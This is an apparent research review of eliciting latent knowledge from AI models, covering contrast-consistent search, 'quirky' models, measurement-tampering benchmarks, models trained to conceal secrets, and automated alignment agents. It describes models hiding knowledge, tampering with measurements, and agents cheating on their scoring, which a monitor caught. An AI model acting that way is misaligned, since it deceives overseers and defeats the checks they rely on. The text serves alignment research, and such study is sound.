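An experiment can refute a proposed solution to a worst-case problem by producing a case in which it fails. It can also check a premise of a counterexample, such as the claim that training sometimes produces a human simulator. But it can't confirm that a proposal works in the worst case, so the criticism that worst-case problems are untestable is partly right.

A worst-case claim covers every plausible way a model might turn out to think, but experimenters can train only a few models. They can disprove the claim by finding one model whose knowledge the reporter hides, but they can't prove it, because a reporter that is honest in a hundred models may still fail in the next, larger one. The breaker says only that training might produce a human simulator, so finding one in a trained network would show that the counterexample is plausible, while failing to find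 one in a hundred networks would not rule it out.

To confirm that a reporter works, experimenters also have to know whether the diamond is there, but if they know, people can check the answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, give this as the reason they could not use questions that defeat human experts. Experimenters usually get around this by choosing questions with known answers, hiding those answers from the method, and using them only for scoring. This imitates people who don't know a fact, but it is much harder to imitate people who lack the concepts in which the model represents the fact (the ontology mismatch).

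### Looking for truth without labels

Before a language model produces a word, it turns its input into long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones without giving it any right answers.

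Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The probe gives the two versions probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true. Training then minimises

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The left-hand term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the right-hand term discourages the probe from assigning 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The method also subtracts the average activations of the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for the "No" versions, so that the probe doesn't just learn which word comes last.

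Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had already trained on most of the questions, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with the right answers. In the test closest to ELK, they put several wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the model. Most models were robust to this, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. CCS applied to UnifiedQA was 82.1 per cent accurate without the misleading examples and 83.8 per cent accurate with them.

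The builder argues that few features of a model other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes/no property of a question meets this condition. For example, a probe could output *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 whenever a question mentions a banana, and the reverse whenever it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and each is either 0 or 1, so the loss is zero, even though the probe has learned nothing about truth. Christiano and colleagues had suspected in 2021 that any consistency check can be passed by something other than truth, since otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine what is true.

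The proof doesn't show which property training will find, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and trained probes to detect whether each review was positive. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, accuracy fell to 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Many of the CCS probes instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

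In a more realistic version, the prompt said that a character, Alice, thought the review was positive or negative, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the prompt described only Alice's general attitude. Almost half of the CCS probes still learned her implied opinion on texts where that attitude applied.

This refutes CCS as a reliable way to find what a model knows. It also gives some support to the breaker's story about human simulators, because the probe picked up somebody else's belief. The support is limited because the prompt more or less contained Alice's opinion, whereas a human simulator has to predict what a person would conclude from the evidence. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have the same trouble distinguishing a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

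### Models that make mistakes for Bob

Mallen and colleagues built models whose errors they could switch on. They trained eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of yes/no questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models. These models answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and make systematic mistakes when the name is "Bob". With sums, for example, a model given the name "Bob" accepts a result if its first digit is one too high, so it accepts 349 + 25 = 474 and rejects 349 + 25 = 374.

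The most demanding test copies the first strategy in the ELK report. The researchers trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, then tried them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. Probes trained on Bob's own labels got 0.53, and probes trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts got 0.87. The best method trained only on Alice's easy questions reached 0.79, closing about three quarters of the gap between those two scores. This share rose with the capability of the underlying model.

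This experiment included a small version of the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator. Alice is always right, so a probe trained on her answers could learn either what is true or what whichever character is answering will say. Probes on the middle layers mostly learned what is true, but some probes on later layers, close to the output, copied Bob's mistakes. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer that does nearly as well as the best one on the training questions. If the best layer scores 0.90, which is 0.40 above chance, they take the first layer that reaches 95 per cent of that margin, which means a score of 0.88.

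This fits the idea behind the ELK report's penalty on reporters that rely on late parts of the predictor's computation. It doesn't test the breaker's counterexample, a reporter that stops as soon as it can predict what people will believe, because the probes' training didn't reward stopping early.

CCS did worse than the best probes. It recovered 54 per cent of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 per cent when trained on everything, which is how its inventors meant it to be used.

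Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple form of anomaly detection. They recorded what the probes in all layers normally output on Alice's easy questions and flagged any question that produced an unusual pattern. The best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with a score of 0.95. This result is promising for the plan Christiano described in November 2022, but the test was much easier than the SmartVault. The detector flags unusual activations without explaining anything, and every bad case has the same simple cause.

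The quirky models may also be unusually easy to read. They had learned the truth before they were trained to make Bob's mistakes, and that training usually changed only a small number of weights. When the researchers retrained all the weights, the best method recovered 69 per cent of the gap, compared with 76 per cent when they changed only a small number in the same models. A model whose training never required a human-like notion of the right answer could be much harder to read.

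### The diamond as a computer program

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the SmartVault into thousands of short Python programs. The vault is a list that contains an object called Diamond. A protector and a robber each run a few commands, and then three checks test the shine of the shiniest object, the hardness of the hardest, and whether a printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the protector overwrites two of the checks so that they always pass. The robber then takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, so all three checks pass even though the diamond is gone.

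A model learned to predict the results of the checks by training on 5,000 trusted programs, in which the checks always matched the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10 per cent of the untrusted programs, every check passed even though the diamond was gone. The methods under test had to score real successes higher than fake ones without access to the truth about the untrusted programs.

Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. It is unclear how well they performed, because Roger and colleagues write in one place that none came close to a probe trained on the truth, and in another that all four came close.

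The researchers built three other datasets. In one, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI with a profit target, which may earn the money or forge the bank's website before the auditor looks. The best method was still far from perfect. It trained a probe to recognise cases where the measurements disagreed, on the theory that failed tampering resembles successful tampering. In another dataset, the model had to recognise programs that pass their tests but are wrong, and none of the new methods helped much.

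Some probes trained only on trusted stories did worse than guessing because they scored fake successes above real ones. This is the ELK report's first strategy failing on an actual model. These probes had learned something that matched the truth in the easy cases but gave the wrong answer in the hard ones. The breaker describes this general kind of failure, although there is no evidence that the probes had learned to imitate a human observer.

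The researchers wrote the tampering into the data, and no AI tried to deceive anyone. They had also written the diamond programs, so they understood every trick in them.

### Hidden knowledge in 2025 and 2026

Newer work often gives the model something to hide. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One model, for instance, writes replies that fit a female user but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. A second language model, the auditor, then tries to guess the secret. The most effective techniques involved writing the first words of the model's reply and letting it continue, which often made it reveal what it knew.

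These techniques don't need access to the model's internals. That makes them easy to use, but it also suggests that the secrets were not very deep, in that the model had a word for each secret and had learned not to output it.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) takes an approach closer to the ELK reporter. It trains a second persona inside the model, which can use the model's internal states and is supposed to reveal the model's knowledge. *MechELK* (2026) instead searches for where the network stores a piece of knowledge, checks that those locations affect the network's behaviour, and then elicits the knowledge. It reports success in 78.3 per cent of the cases in which the model's answer was wrong or evasive. Researchers can calculate such a figure only if they already know which answers are wrong.

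*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses the terms "direct translator" and "human simulator" from the ELK report. During training, the model learns what evaluators of different quality would accept. After training, people ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This resembles the contest proposal to train on a series of better and better human judges, and ARC's counterexample to that proposal applies here too. The model may learn to satisfy an evaluator who is better than any in training but can still be fooled. Experimenters could test for this by leaving the best evaluator out of training and checking the model's answers to questions that evaluator gets wrong.

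The table compares the settings of four of these experiments with the hard case.

| Experiment | What the method isn't told | What people understand anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search | Any right answers | Every question and its answer |
| Quirky models | The truth when Bob is present | Bob's mistakes, which the researchers designed |
| Diamond programs | Whether a passed check is genuine | Every kind of tampering |
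| Secret knowledge | The secret | The concept that the secret uses |

None of these tests involves an ontology mismatch. Much of the newer work starts from evidence that language models represent truth along simple directions in their activations. This helps anyone supervising such a model, but it is nearly the opposite of what the breaker assumes. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they can be expected to contain human concepts. A system trained mainly on video or sensor readings might not, and success with language models is weak evidence that the same methods would work on it.

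### Theory first, or measurement first?

In *My research methodology*, Christiano puts theory first, but he doesn't want experimenters to wait until a method works on paper. Experimenters need practice, and the field needs teams that have made alignment methods work on real systems. Experiments may also reveal a danger that no theorist has thought of, or a fact that makes alignment easier, and he would rather learn of either early. He is therefore less opposed to experiments than the worst-case standard suggests.

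Supporters of the rival view think measured progress on realistic failures is worth more than progress on an imagined one. They can say that they learn within days whether an idea works, and that they avoid what worried Turner, which was players arguing about questions they could test. Christiano and colleagues think that people who expect alignment to go well in practice are implicitly relying on one of two hopes. The first is that ELK will turn out to be easy, perhaps because models trained on questions that people can answer will stay honest on harder ones. The second is that weaker AI systems that people can supervise will help solve the problem before it becomes dangerous.

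The quirky models give some support to the hope that ELK is easy, but the generated stories are evidence against it. A paper from August 2026 is relevant to the hope that AI will do the work.

### Failures that a program can score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describe work from Anthropic with almost the opposite format to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). They chose ten failures with existing public benchmarks, such as flattering the user, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and saying things the model knows are false. They give ELK as an example of a task too hard to supervise for this approach.

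For each failure, five AI agents work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent reads the literature, proposes a training method, and applies it to a small model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program measures how much of the gap to a perfect score the method closes on each of three to five benchmarks, then takes the geometric mean of those fractions. If a method closes 40 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third, it scores about 25 per cent. If it closes none of the gap on the third, it scores zero overall. A method that clearly damages the model's general abilities is disqualified.

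The agents' best method reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark they had never seen. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents could use only one benchmark, the result didn't carry over to other benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for one of the failures. On all seven failures the researchers worked on, the agents found a better idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues point out, because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores and the researchers had no chance to improve their ideas after seeing a result.

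In an early study on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours looking for training data to align an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten failures, against 72 per cent for the released version. But Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same kind of audit, so the scores are weak evidence of how the two versions compare on other failures.

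No ELK proposal has produced comparable results. The speed comes from the scoring, which lets the agents try hundreds of ideas without asking a person to judge each one. The agents can also cheat on the scoring, and a monitor caught them doing so in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

Chen and colleagues admit that their agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. A builder–breaker statement can help here because it describes a failure before anyone knows how to measure it. Deception benchmarks, for example, can score a model for saying what it knows to be false only if researchers can establish what it knows, which is the problem ELK tries to solve.

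Simply giving the ELK game to the same agents would be risky. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could go wrong even if no AI sabotages it. Much of alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. The agents' results may look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. People could then deploy the next system with false confidence.

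It makes sense to automate the breaker before the builder, because the risk is lower. When an AI breaker describes a concrete counterexample, people can examine it, and a bad one wastes some of their time. But if an AI builder argues that no counterexample exists, people have to trust an argument they may not be able to check.

### What to test early

The easiest test is a distraction like the bananas. Before anyone builds a theory on a method for finding knowledge, they should add an irrelevant word or a character's opinion to the data and check whether the method finds that instead of knowledge. If it does, the builder can start revising the method right away.

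Researchers should then try to produce the breaker's bad reporter on purpose. The ELK report's Game of Life example would suit this well. Researchers could train a network to predict the grid and use a simple program in place of the human. The program receives only the number of live cells in each large block, and it labels the cases it can judge correctly. The researchers then train a reporter on those labels and test it on cases the program gets wrong. A reporter that repeats the program's mistakes is a human simulator, while one that gives the right answers is translating. The researchers know the right answers because they can see every cell.

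This comes closer to an ontology mismatch than questions about film reviews do. It also tests the ELK report's argument that the translator grows in length faster than the simulator as the objects get bigger. Experimenters could use larger and larger objects and see whether, and at what size, the reporter switches from one to the other.

Claims about the resources a method needs are also worth testing early, at several model sizes, because the trend matters more than any single figure. Theorists should handle the claim that no bad reporter exists, since no number of experiments can establish it.

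Some results should make the authors change the problem.

- **The bad reporter never appears.** If reporters keep translating honestly as the objects grow, in several kinds of network and under several training methods, the authors should look for the reason. They can then add it to the problem as an assumption that builders may use, and ask breakers to attack that.
- **The method fails in a different way.** The probes trained on trusted stories failed without obviously imitating a person. If this happens often, the human simulator is too narrow a description of the danger, and the list of test cases needs the new failure.
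- **Nobody can build the hard case.** If years of attempts produce no network, even a tiny one, whose concepts fail to line up with those of its simulated human, the authors should stop treating the mismatch as the main obstacle and look for a test case that they can build.

A high score on questions whose answers people already know is a reason to try the method on a network with stranger concepts, not to change the problem.
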